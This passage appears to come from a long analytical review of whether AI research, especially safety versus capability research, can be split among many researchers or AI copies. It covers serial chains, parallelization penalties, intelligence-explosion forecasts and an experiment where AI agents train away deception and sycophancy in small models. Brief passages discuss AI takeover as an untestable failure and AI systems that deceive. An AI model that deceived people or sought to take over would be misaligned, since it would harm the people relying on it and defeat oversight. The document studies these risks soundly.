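In the first row, the next doubling is twice as hard, but four times as many researchers can usefully work on it, so it takes half as long. In the last row, the extra useful researchers only just offset the extra difficulty, so the next doubling takes as long as the one before. The chips can run four times as many researchers in every row. If the ceiling on useful researchers rose by less than a factor of two, each doubling would take longer than the one before.

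*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* reaches something like the third case by considering how long each round of improvement takes. Progress is exponential while people do all the research. It then accelerates as AI systems take over and shorten each round, settles at a faster exponential rate once the rounds run at machine speed, and later slows as technology approaches its limits.

Other models also have ceilings, but for different reasons. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a formula in which thinking can only partly replace computing power. Under one assumption about how well thinking can replace it, an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast as today, because they would all share the same chips.

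In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the scarce input is people. If AI can do a share a of research tasks and computing power is unlimited, research capacity cannot exceed

L / (1 − a)^(1/(1−σ))

L is the amount of human labour, and σ, which is below 1 here, measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is 0.5, the limit is 100 times what people could do alone. As σ approaches zero and every task becomes indispensable, the limit falls to ten times, the same as Amdahl's law gives when people do the remaining tenth.

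This limit rises without bound as AI learns to do the remaining tasks. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) use a similar process to argue that bottlenecks do not overturn their forecast if tasks are automated fast enough. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, in which growth becomes infinite in the model. Fast automation does not answer Trammell, because his ceiling remains even after AI can do every task. To answer him, one would have to show that the technology for dividing research also improves fast enough, or that the initial jump is so large that the ceiling takes effect too late to matter.

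Trammell says that whether the ceiling will prevent or even delay an explosion is an empirical question that people have barely studied, and he does not claim that it will do either. Forecasters have long allowed for weaker forms of the problem. For example, Davidson and Houlden's model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) includes a parameter for diminishing returns to parallel labour. Trammell adds a limit that researchers can raise only by improving their tools.

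### An experiment with growing teams

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. Beyond some size, additional agents would mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. Repeating the trial with better coordination tools would show how much that limit rises, and so how quickly investment can raise it.

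The problem he suggests is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as quickly as possible. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the training took the equivalent of 45 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips in early 2024. Contributors had cut this to three minutes by January 2025 and later to two minutes and 20 seconds.

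The experiment would have to distinguish between losses from working in parallel and the rising difficulty of the problem. A group of a hundred agents may slow down because its members duplicate each other's work, or because they have already found the easy improvements. One way to tell is to compare how long groups of different sizes take to reach the same record, since they all cover the same ground and face the same difficulty. If one agent needs three days and ten agents need one day, the ten progress three times as fast as the one, which gives a λ of about 0.48 over that range.

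Existing measurements do not quite show how many researchers can usefully work at once. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that each further 1% improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. At that price, cutting the record time by another 20% would cost about $55,000. But we cannot infer from a dollar cost whether ten programmers could make the improvement in a tenth of the time. Early evidence on AI agents is discouraging. Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* finds that the gains from adding agents often shrink very quickly on harder problems.

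*The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* also suggests looking at the contest's history. If two improvements work independently, different people could have found them at the same time, but if the second helps only once the first is in place, people probably had to find them in order. Checking the whole record this way would give an estimate of its serial depth without running any agents.

Research may be less parallel elsewhere than in the speedrun. Speedrun contestants learn within minutes whether an idea works, and everyone agrees on what counts as an improvement. A large training run can take months, and a theoretical problem may have no score. These differences may matter because, according to *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, prompt feedback lets a project make better use of large resources.

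### Growth in the tools for dividing research

Yudkowsky thought that growth would bring more researchers, while Grace thought it would bring more work from each researcher. Trammell's argument suggests a third answer. A richer economy has better tools, and some of them let researchers do at the same time what they used to do in order. Research can then become more parallel even if nobody joins the field or works faster.

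These tools don't have to be machines. A commenter in the 2013 discussion made a similar point about peer review. If referees have checked a result, other scientists can build on it without repeating the work, and strangers in many places can contribute to the same problem. Standard units, shared databases and scientific journals help in a similar way.

This third kind of growth does not necessarily favour capability research. Suppose a new method turns half of the serial work in each project of the invented race into parallel work. Safety research now has 10 serial years and 110 person-years of parallel work, so its ten people finish after 21 years. Capability research converts only 2.5 serial years and finishes after 27.5 years. The more serial project gains more because it had more serial work to convert.

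Such a method would probably also add work. Researchers who start a step before they know the result of the previous one must prepare for several possible results, most of which will be wrong. Suppose each converted serial year therefore becomes five person-years of parallel work. Safety research then takes 25 years and still finishes before capability research, which takes 27.6.

Tools that only help large groups coordinate have the opposite effect. If 100 capability researchers get in each other's way so much that only 50 can work usefully, their project takes 55 years. If better coordination lets all 100 work usefully, it takes 30 years. The ten safety researchers already know what the others in their group are doing, so they gain little. They still finish after 30 years and lose their 25-year lead.

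Trammell's term covers both kinds of tool. The factory simulator removes the need to take turns, while agent teams mainly help many workers share a job. To tell which projects growth helps, we would need to know which kind of tool improves faster and whether it suits the work. A simulator may not help a mathematician who is still looking for the right concept, for example, because there may be nothing to simulate yet.

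*How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* is a discussion thread about how AI safety researchers could divide up theoretical work that seems to need one person thinking alone for years. Its examples are Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. The thread assumes for the sake of discussion that this sort of work is the main bottleneck in safety research.

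Better tools may also reduce the number of people on a project. In Fourie's economic model in *AI and the Research Team*, AI makes it cheaper to carry out research, which lets laboratories expand, but it also takes over tasks that people can write down as rules. Team size can therefore rise at first and fall later. Under his chosen assumptions, Fourie forecasts with 90% confidence that a team whose work AI could take over completely will reach its peak size between 2026 and 2030. After that peak, human headcount would be a poor guide to how parallel research had become, because fewer people might be directing far more simultaneous work.

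## Whether safety research is more serial than capability research

Extra researchers favour capability research only if safety research is more serial. Yudkowsky based this premise on his own view of the work, and Grace granted it without defending it. Later writers have debated it in more detail, usually using the newer term "alignment research" for work on giving AI systems the goals their makers intend.

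### A chain of 25 years

In 2022, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrated the premise with hypothetical numbers. Suppose aligning a very powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 form four chains of 25 years each, and adding people to a chain does not shorten it.

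The four chains can run side by side, so the serial depth is 25 years rather than 100. While four people work on the chains, 36 others can do the 180 five-year pieces, five pieces each, in the same 25 years. Adding a forty-first researcher would not shorten the work. Soares thought it more realistic that one person in ten does the job correctly, and only half the time. The parallel part would then need 720 people instead of 36, but the chains would still take 25 years.

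If powerful AI is 26 years away, safety research can finish with a year to spare. If AI arrives two years sooner, safety research finishes a year late, even if all 900 person-years of parallel work are done in exchange. Soares was answering researchers who defend work that advances both capabilities and alignment by saying it advances alignment more. He thought they were using up serial time, which alignment was short of, to get parallel work done.

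Only 2.5% of the work in his example lies on the longest chain, so a project can be almost entirely parallel and still miss a deadline because of its serial part. But the two lost years matter only if the deadline falls close to the end of the chain. If AI is 40 years away, safety research finishes in time even with the loss, and if AI is 20 years away, it would have been late anyway. If AI is equally likely to arrive at any time from 10 to 50 years ahead, moving the date two years closer has a 5% chance of making safety research late when it would otherwise have finished in time.

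### When everything goes faster

Losing two years is fatal in Soares's example because capability research speeds up while the serial chains of safety research take as long as before. Growth of the kind Grace described would speed up both. If everyone works about 8% faster, AI arrives after 24 years instead of 26, but a 25-year chain takes only 23 years and still finishes before AI arrives.

In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Robert Wiblin asked Christiano how pleased we should be if all AI research, both safety and capability, went 20% faster. Christiano answered that it does not matter much for alignment, and he had made a similar argument about progress in general in 2013. With this speed-up, AI in Soares's example would arrive after 21.7 years and the chains would end after 20.8, leaving ten months to spare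 instead of twelve.

Christiano thought faster AI would mainly benefit people and animals living in the next hundred years. He considered the long-term effects small and could not tell whether they were good or bad. They depend on things like how much computing hardware exists when powerful AI arrives and how much world politics has changed by then.

Christiano would also have given up some time for a better field. He imagined a world with twice as many people in machine learning, half of whom cared about the long-term future, and thought it sounded like a good trade even though it left less time to work on alignment. If safety research includes 25 years of steps that must be done in order, and they only just fit in the time available, this trade could be disastrous. He evidently did not think serial time was so scarce.

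One reason may be that he had come to expect an easier problem. He told Wiblin that six years earlier he had thought an AI would need to understand exactly what humans want over the very long term. By 2019 he thought an AI might only need to respect people's short-term preferences well enough for them to stay in control and correct its course. That goal may need less theory in advance. He also thought it more likely than not that people would find a good solution.

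### Why theory might take a generation

Soares's examples of serial work, which the discussion thread on dividing theoretical work later borrowed, were Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's algebraic geometry. Soares thought that in both cases somebody had to withdraw for several years and rebuild the basic concepts. But Einstein, who spent about eight years on general relativity, got help with the mathematics from his friend Marcel Grossmann, and Grothendieck ran a seminar whose members developed and wrote up much of the new theory. Others could help once somebody had a direction to follow, but more helpers probably wouldn't have cut Einstein's eight years to one.

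Soares also thought some progress has to wait for new people. A field often grows up around concepts that are slightly wrong. Its students learn the techniques, and some are young enough to find a different way of looking at the problem. He saw this pattern in the history of analysis, metamathematics and quantum physics. If alignment needs three such rounds, he argued, the field will not get through them in five years, however large and well funded it becomes.

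The aether is an example of a wrong concept that held a field back. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) recalls that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in this medium for light waves despite a lack of evidence. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Having more physicists who all believed in the aether would not necessarily have shortened the 18 years between those events.

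Grace counted replacing an experienced researcher with an ignorant one as a loss, but Soares thought that a newcomer's fresh start sometimes lets a field escape a bad idea. Economic growth does little to make the next generation of researchers arrive sooner.

This changes the effect of Wiblin's 20% speed-up. Suppose that 10 of the 25 years in each chain are spent waiting for a new generation, and the speed-up shortens only the other 15. Each chain then takes 22.5 years, but AI arrives after 21.7, so safety research finishes ten months too late even though researchers in both fields sped up equally.

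### Whether alignment researchers add up

Soares has also argued that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that a team four times as large would not finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, a skilled newcomer with a promising vision usually starts a new line of research instead of speeding up an existing one.

Some people replied that more independent attempts raise the chance that one of them succeeds. More attempts can also bring the first success forward. Suppose every attempt eventually succeeds and is equally likely to take any time from 15 to 35 years. A single attempt takes 25 years on average. With nine attempts, the average time to the first success falls to 17 years, and with 99 it falls to 15.2. The first few extra attempts save the most time, but no number of attempts brings the average below 15 years.

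Others replied that new fields often look like this, and Christiano's account in 2019 fits that. He told Wiblin that alignment still lacked a mature method that everyone expected to make progress, but was moving towards one. At OpenAI, where he then worked, some people had started from debate, in which two AIs argue and a person judges, and others from amplification, in which a person answers hard questions with help from AI assistants. The two groups were beginning to run each other's kinds of experiment, and he saw less of a gap with researchers at DeepMind than before. These researchers were starting to stack, although much of their work was experimental and Soares's argument is strongest for theory.

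A commenter with experience of academic research suggested that stacking is rare. He estimated that between 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000 pairs of competent researchers share a way of looking at a new problem and get on well enough to make each other more productive. At those odds, a group of ten researchers, which contains 45 pairs, has between a 4% and a 20% chance of containing a match. A group of 100 contains 4,950 pairs and would have about 5 to 25 matches on average. Researchers in a small field could therefore appear never to stack, while a larger field could have several productive partnerships if the right people find each other.

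### Ways to divide theoretical work

In the thread on dividing theoretical work, the same commenter proposed a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine learning theorist and a manager, guessing that about 1% would succeed. If the teams' chances are independent, a hundred teams have a 63% chance of at least one success. If they have all learned the same wrong concepts, they will probably fail together. Either way, each team has to work through the whole chain of steps itself.

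Another suggestion was to give one theorist a large staff. Some would cook and mow the lawn, others would collect and compare the literature, and experts would be on call to answer questions that might otherwise take the theorist days. The staff would speed up the theorist's work without dividing the chain. If their help raises the theorist's daily thinking time from five hours to seven, a chain that would have taken 25 years takes about 18. In this case, adding workers produces what Grace meant by more work per person.

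Some commenters doubted that safety research resembles theoretical work. One pointed out that Soares's examples all came from mathematics and theory, while engineering divides much more easily, as fast technological progress in wartime shows. The reply was that alignment was not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knew how to solve it even in principle. Once somebody found the right framework, an enormous number of engineers could help build on it. If so, extra researchers do little for safety in the early years but a great deal later.

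The first commenter also argued that we may not know which chains to work on until parallel research has given us some results, and that twenty years on the wrong chain would bring us no closer to a solution. Another commenter thought a complete theory might be unnecessary, because if people can develop practical methods for keeping AI systems of roughly human ability safe, those systems could help align the next ones.

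### Serial steps in capability research

A long chain of serial work in safety research is a disadvantage only if capability research has a shorter one. In the invented race, capability research takes 30 years, five of them serial. The table shows the effect of doubling both projects' headcount when more of those 30 years are serial. Safety research takes 25 years in every row.

| Serial years in capability research | Parallel person-years | Time with twice the people | Who finishes first |
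|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,500 | 17.5 years | Capability, by 7.5 years |
| 15 | 1,500 | 22.5 years | Capability, by 2.5 years |
| 20 | 1,000 | 25 years | A tie |
| 25 | 500 | 27.5 years | Safety, by 2.5 years |

One reader of Soares's model asked whether building a powerful AI might have the same structure. If it does, and the serial part is the bottleneck, researchers who do parallel capability work are not bringing AI much closer. The reader guessed that Soares expected few or no long serial chains in capability research, because existing methods might be enough.

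Christiano saw a real possibility that the algorithms of 2019 would suffice after another decade or two of growth in computing power. Wiblin mentioned an OpenAI estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs had risen 300,000-fold in six years. Developers achieved part of this increase by spending more, which does not require waiting for better chips. But Christiano expected that they could not keep up that pace for long, because the cost would become too large a share of the economy. He guessed that a further thousandfold or perhaps ten-thousandfold increase was possible.

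Progress would then depend more on better hardware. Christiano said hardware development is expensive and requires a lot of experimentation, and he agreed with Wiblin that it involves long lags. Each generation of chips also builds on the one before. Capability research therefore has its own chains of serial steps, both in hardware development and, as Trammell described, inside a training run. These chains matter less if researchers can easily substitute clever algorithms for better hardware. Christiano thought this case was more dangerous, because AI could then advance very quickly once AI systems did the thinking.

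Some safety research also has to wait for capability research. A commenter gave an example from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. People can mostly make sense of the patterns that large networks trained on photographs learn to detect, but not those learned by much smaller networks trained on handwritten digits. Researchers who study these patterns therefore needed somebody to build the larger networks first.

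This kind of dependence makes the last stretch before powerful AI especially important. Suppose the final five years of safety work require a system that first exists three years before the dangerous one. Safety research will then be two years late whether the dangerous AI arrives in 20 years or in 50. A longer gap between the two systems would help, whereas slower progress before the first one appears would not. Soares doubted that much time would be left by then. He also doubted that people would take alignment much more seriously with a misaligned AI in front of them, and argued that even if they did, the serial work would not get done in time.

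### Which research AI could speed up first

AI systems may soon do much of the work in both safety and capability research. One forecaster spent about a week estimating which areas of AI research would first become ten times faster with AI's help. He scored five safety areas and five capability areas from 1 to 10 on seven factors, including the length of typical tasks, the need for new insights and how easily researchers can check a result. He averaged his scores with those of three AI models, giving more weight to his own.

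| Area | Kind | Overall score | Ease of checking results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that turns models into agents | Capability | 7.4 | 7.5 |
| Cheaper training and running of models | Capability | 7.1 | 9.1 |
| Producing and selecting training data | Capability | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| Training after the first large run | Capability | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Safety | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| Control of AI that may be untrustworthy | Safety | 5.8 | 4.4 |
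| Interpretability | Safety | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| Better algorithms for the first large run | Capability | 5.4 | 7.5 |
| Supervising AI on work people cannot easily judge | Safety | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 4.0 | 1.4 |

Capability research averages 6.45 and safety research 5.21, so he expected most capability areas to speed up first. Nearly all of this gap comes from how easy results are to check. If we remove that factor and keep his other weights, the averages are 6.0 and 5.9.

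The forecaster explicitly left out how well the work divides among many researchers, so his scores do not measure serial depth, but they suggest that safety research is a mixture. Alignment theory, the area closest to Soares's chains, has the lowest overall score and by far the lowest score for insight. Tests for dangerous abilities score higher than the search for better algorithms, which needs a lot of computing power.

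A commenter thought the forecaster had underestimated how slow capability research would become. If an AI can already do most week-long tasks, researchers need longer tasks to find out whether a new version is better. They can run thousands of these tests at once, but if each takes a month, ten rounds of improvement still take ten months. The commenter made an exception for capability work with a quick substitute measure, such as making training cheaper or predicting text more accurately. He expected many areas of safety research to need only tests that last minutes or hours.

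The most direct test of alignment would also take a very long time, because someone would have to run an AI until it had enough power to take over and then see whether it did. Nobody can do this safely, so researchers use shorter tests, which are quick partly because they don't measure what researchers most want to know.

### Automated work on measurable failures

Soares had already described alignment work as ranging from more parallel to more serial. Work close to observing how existing systems behave is more parallel, because many people can observe at once, while work that needs new concepts is more serial. An experiment from August 2026 tested AI systems on work near the parallel end.

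Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents try to fix ten known faults in small language models, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and obedience to disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the faulty model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The agents never saw the test questions, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

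The best-scoring methods beat the untrained model on all ten faults, including on a test that the agents had not been optimizing for. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The agents worked in sequence as well as in parallel. They produced roughly 150 scored methods for a fault, or about 30 for each agent, and their best scores rose steadily as they learned from earlier attempts. A chain of 30 steps fits into two days if each step takes an hour or two, but takes two and a half years if each step takes a month. Chen and colleagues expect slow steps with harder faults, which may appear only after an AI has worked for days, and they worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability.

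Sharing results seemed to help the agents working on flattery. They closed 23.3% of the gap to a perfect score when they could read one another's findings, and 17.1% when they could not. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be chance. The experiment also did not compare five agents with fifty, so it does not show how quickly the gains from a larger team would shrink.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. The comparison favours the agents because the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

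Many agents can work on separate faults at the same time, but the faults are not fully independent, since fixing one can make another worse. In a further trial, Chen and colleagues therefore had an agent work on all ten faults together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, the agent raised the model's score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. In each trial, though, the agent had a score it could try to raise. The results are good evidence that AI can speed up safety work on known, measurable faults, but they leave open whether anyone can divide the search for a new theory.

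### Work that nobody can score

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the hardest parts of alignment have no reliable measure of success. Capability researchers can usually measure the ability they want to improve, change the model and measure again. Alignment researchers have to judge from indirect evidence whether a powerful AI will behave badly once it is free to do so, and these judgements can be wrong in ways that reviewers consistently miss.

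Work that is hard to check can become serial when researchers discover mistakes late. Suppose a theory has ten steps, each of which takes a year and has a 20% chance of containing an error. If researchers notice every error at the end of the year and repeat the step, the theory takes 12.5 years on average. If they learn only at the end whether the whole theory works, each attempt has an 11% chance of success, and one team would need about 93 years on average.

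Twenty teams could do better. If their errors are independent, there is a 90% chance that at least one gets every step right in ten years. But extra researchers cannot replace the final test needed to find out which team succeeded, and for a very powerful AI the only conclusive test may be to release it.

Errors may not be independent either. If ten papers each have a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that an AI is safe, and they err independently, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rest on the same assumption, and it has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least one in ten. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when copies of one AI do the research, because the copies share their training and many of their mistakes.

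Researchers hope to split a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can check, for example by having two AIs debate it until they reach a single decisive point. Bowkis and colleagues object that experts will still disagree on some of the smaller questions, and that existing methods do not combine the answers properly when their errors are correlated. The method is useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but how often that is true in alignment research is an open question.

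AI researchers might also get through serial work before a rival catches up. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* suggests that a cautious coalition with even a fairly small lead could get a lot of alignment research done if it pauses dangerous capability work once its AI systems are very productive. With a three-month lead, AI researchers would have to work a hundred times as fast as people to finish one of Soares's 25-year chains. A hundred times as many researchers working at human speed would finish only the first three months of the chain.

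## How AI forecasts treat more copies and faster copies

A company whose AI systems do research can use extra computing power to run more copies of a system or run each copy faster. More copies resemble the extra researchers that Yudkowsky expected from growth, and faster copies resemble the extra work per person that Grace expected.

Suppose AI systems replace the people in the invented race and can do 100 times as much work in each project. If there are 100 times as many of them, working at human speed, safety research takes 20 + 100/1,000 = 20.1 years and capability research takes 5 + 2,500/10,000 = 5.25 years. If there are as many of them as there were people, but they work 100 times as fast, both projects finish in under four months. Many forecasts of AI progress count both cases as 100 times as much research.

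### A thousand slow copies or ten fast ones

Forecasters rarely divide a project into serial and parallel parts. Most use λ, the exponent that measures how much is lost when more researchers work at once. If the loss applies to the number of copies but not to their speed, then

research output = v × N^λ

N is the number of copies, v is each copy's speed as a multiple of a person's, and one human researcher's output is 1. With a λ of 0.5, a thousand copies at human speed produce about 32 times one researcher's output. Ten copies at 100 times human speed produce 100 × 10^0.5, or about 316 times. The table compares the two teams at other values of λ.

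| λ | 1,000 copies at human speed | 10 copies at 100 times human speed | Advantage of the fast team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.7 | 126 | 501 | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 32 | 316 | 10 times |
| 0.1 | 2 | 126 | 63 times |

The comparison assumes that running one copy 100 times as fast takes as much computing power as running 100 copies at the original speed. Greenblatt and Lifland make the same assumption in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. They imagine a company that can run an AI researcher at 50 times human speed on about ten H100 chips, or at human speed on a fifth of a chip. Ten chips can therefore run one fast researcher or fifty at human speed. They add that this ignores the efficiency gained by running an AI more slowly.

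That efficiency comes from a chip working on requests from many copies at once, which keeps it busy. To answer one copy sooner, the chip has to handle fewer at a time, so faster output tends to cost more per word. If copies could be traded for speed one for one, the price per word would be the same at every speed.

Suppose a laboratory charges six times as much per word for output that arrives two and a half times as fast. A fast copy then costs 15 times as much per hour as a slow one, so the money for 150 slow copies pays for only ten fast ones. The slow team produces more if λ is 0.5, about 12 against 8, but the fast team produces more if λ is 0.1, about 3.1 against 1.7.

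With a λ of 0.5, paying for speed makes sense only if the speed rises by a larger factor than the price per word. But the prices customers pay are only a rough guide to what a laboratory spends to run its own AI researchers, because those prices include profit and depend on how much people in a hurry will pay. A larger budget also can't make a single copy arbitrarily fast on today's chips, because a language model produces its output piece by piece, and each piece depends on the ones before.

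### A later start and a bigger jump

In 2023, Tom Davidson published a model of how quickly AI could go from doing 20% of the tasks in the economy to doing all of them. In his model, better AI attracts more investment and helps with research on chips and software, which leads to still better AI. With his best-guess settings, including a λ of 0.7, the model predicts full automation in 2040.

Trent Kannegieter, who reviewed the model that year, thought this λ was far too high. A machine learning study cited in the model had estimated values between 0.02 and 0.13. He also expected investors who did not understand AI to pay for hopeless projects, and rival companies and countries to duplicate one another's work. Lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1 delayed full automation by five years, to 2045.

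The delay depends on the model's other settings. A commenter found that the same change added only two years on the aggressive settings, which put full automation in 2027 with a λ of 0.7, and three years on the settings the commenter preferred. Kannegieter agreed that the five-year delay applied only to the best-guess settings. The commenter also pointed out that many industries have secretive rivals and ignorant investors, so their presence in AI does not show that AI research is unusually wasteful. Kannegieter agreed that he needed to compare AI with other fields, but still thought that hype drew more money from uninformed investors into AI.

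Davidson allowed that his λ might be too high, but gave reasons to doubt the lowest estimates. When spending on a field rises, so do salaries, which can look like a loss from working in parallel. Suppose funding doubles but salaries rise by 25%, so the field has only 1.6 times as many researchers. If research output rises by half, λ is about 0.59 measured against spending, but 0.86 measured against headcount. Davidson had based his investment figures on how fast the number of people could grow, so using a λ estimated from spending would count the rise in salaries twice. He also expected AI researchers to avoid the decline in average ability that comes with hiring more people.

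His most important point was that if working in parallel is very wasteful, a company with AI researchers can avoid the waste by running fewer copies much faster. A low λ therefore delays human-level AI but can also make the jump in research output larger once that AI arrives.

The jump in research speed is larger only if there are fewer AI copies than people they replace. Suppose 1,000 people do AI research, and computers can then run either 100,000 AI researchers at human speed or fewer at higher speed. With N AI researchers running at v times human speed, research becomes v × (N/1,000)^λ times as fast.

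| Use of the same computing power | Speed-up with λ = 0.7 | Speed-up with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 copies at human speed | 25 times | 1.6 times |
| 1,000 copies at 100 times human speed | 100 times | 100 times |
| 100 copies at 1,000 times human speed | 200 times | 794 times |

With 100 very fast copies, the lower λ makes the jump about four times as large, as Davidson argued. With 1,000 copies, λ makes no difference, because the team is the same size as before. With 100,000, the lower λ almost eliminates the jump.

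Suppose that the next important advance after full automation would take the original 1,000 people 20 years. The 100 very fast copies need about five weeks if λ is 0.7 and nine days if it is 0.1. On the best-guess dates, the advance still comes in 2040 with the higher λ and 2045 with the lower one. The larger speedup at the lower λ makes up for almost none of the five-year delay, so people have five more years to prepare for human-level AI but less time to react to what follows. If the company can only run copies at human speed, a low λ delays both full automation and the advance after it. The advance comes within a year of full automation when λ is 0.7, but takes more than 12 years when λ is 0.1.

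Five more years before full automation would also mean five more years for people to do serial work on safety.

Part of the five-year delay from lowering λ may arise because the model treats making researchers faster like adding more researchers. The commenter noticed that its equations apply λ to all research output, and gave the example of an AI that takes over coding. If coding used to fill half of the researchers' time, the same people now work twice as fast, and output should double because nobody new gets in their way. But if a model raises all research effort to the power λ, output rises by a factor of only 1.6 with a λ of 0.7 and 1.07 with a λ of 0.1.

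### How later models count AI researchers

Many later models still combine the number of copies and their speed into one quantity of research labour. A model that raises v × N to the power λ gives the same output for a thousand copies at human speed as for ten copies at 100 times human speed. With a λ of 0.5, that output is about 32 for both teams, and the fast team's tenfold advantage disappears. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* describes the models of Eth and Davidson, Davidson and Houlden, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as measuring research by this single quantity.

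Eth and Davidson's model, in Forethought's report on automating AI research, has a test for an intelligence explosion that does not need a separate value for λ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, combines better models, lower running costs and more chips into total AI cognitive labour, which was growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour when they wrote.

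Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, count AI labour as the number of copies that the available computing power can run. They call λ a "potential parallelization penalty" and assume only that it is no more than 1. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, prefer to measure how strongly research responds to better AI at the time rather than assume a constant λ, because nobody yet understands well how human and AI researchers combine.

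| Model | λ | Treatment of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | 0.7 as a best guess | Counts as more research effort |
| Forethought | Not needed separately for its main test | Counts as more research effort |
| Whitfill and Wu | At most 1 | Not included, since AI labour is a number of copies |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 0.75 | Part of total cognitive labour |
| *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* | At most 1 | Enters through the length of each round of improvement |
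| Cunningham and colleagues | Can change over time | Part of the measured effect of better AI on research |

Leaving out speed can change whether a model predicts an intelligence explosion. Suppose λ is 0.5, and each doubling of AI efficiency makes the next one about 1.7 times as hard to find. If the company uses each gain in efficiency to run twice as many copies, research output rises by a factor of 1.4, which is less than the rise in difficulty, so progress slows. If it runs the same copies twice as fast, output doubles and progress accelerates. If the first doubling takes a year, the tenth takes almost five years with more copies, but two and a half months with faster ones.

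By the tenth doubling, the fast copies would run at 512 times their original speed, which may be impossible. But even a smaller gain in speed could matter when a forecast is close to the threshold for self-accelerating progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats efficiency gains like population growth among AI researchers. It estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort produces about 1.07 doublings in the supply of AI labour, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Progress can accelerate by itself only if this figure is above 1 and AI learns to do new research tasks quickly enough. Both conditions hold in 49% of the paper's simulations.

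If λ is 0.75 and all the efficiency gain went into speed, the same algebra would raise the estimate from 1.07 to about 1.43. An explosion would still depend on AI learning the remaining research tasks and on whether copies could keep getting faster. But efficiency is the weaker of the paper's two conditions in 80% of its simulations, so it matters whether the extra efficiency produces more researchers or faster ones.

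### Slow corporations

Greenblatt and Lifland ask people who doubt that fast AI researchers would help much to imagine slower human researchers. Their thought experiment compares three companies with the same total computing power but different amounts of time and staff. SlowCorp has a week to use the computing power, NormalCorp has a year, and AutomatedCorp has 50 years.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
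|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Nobody above the median | Like a leading AI company | All world-class |
| Total computing power | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

AutomatedCorp represents a company that runs 200,000 AI researchers for one year at 50 times human speed. Working day and night accounts for about a factor of three of that speed.

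Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's total progress on algorithms. They argue that if losing so much time and talent slows research at least tenfold, gaining time and talent should speed it up by a similar factor. They therefore expect AutomatedCorp to progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is about 20 times.

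They tried to allow for the waste in larger teams. The staff grows fivefold from SlowCorp to NormalCorp and 50-fold from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp. The two increases have about the same effect if λ is 0.7 for the smaller and 0.3 for the larger, since 5^0.7 and 50^0.3 are both a little over three.

With a λ of 0.3, AutomatedCorp's researchers would produce 50 × 50^0.3, or about 160, times as much as NormalCorp's, even without better staff. Greenblatt and Lifland's guess of 20 is an eighth of that. Their companies all have the same computing power for experiments, so limits on experiments could explain much of the gap.

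In this example, a larger penalty weakens the jump, because AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many researchers as NormalCorp. If λ were 0.1 over the whole range, AutomatedCorp's labour would be worth 74 times NormalCorp's instead of 160. Davidson's argument would apply only if AutomatedCorp gave up most of its copies for even more speed.

The comparison with SlowCorp may also exaggerate what AutomatedCorp would gain. People need time to start a project and remember where they left off, so a week's work may be worth less than a fiftieth of a year's. SlowCorp also loses all its best people, while NormalCorp already has some. If a few exceptional researchers matter most, losing them may hurt a company more than making everyone exceptional would help it.

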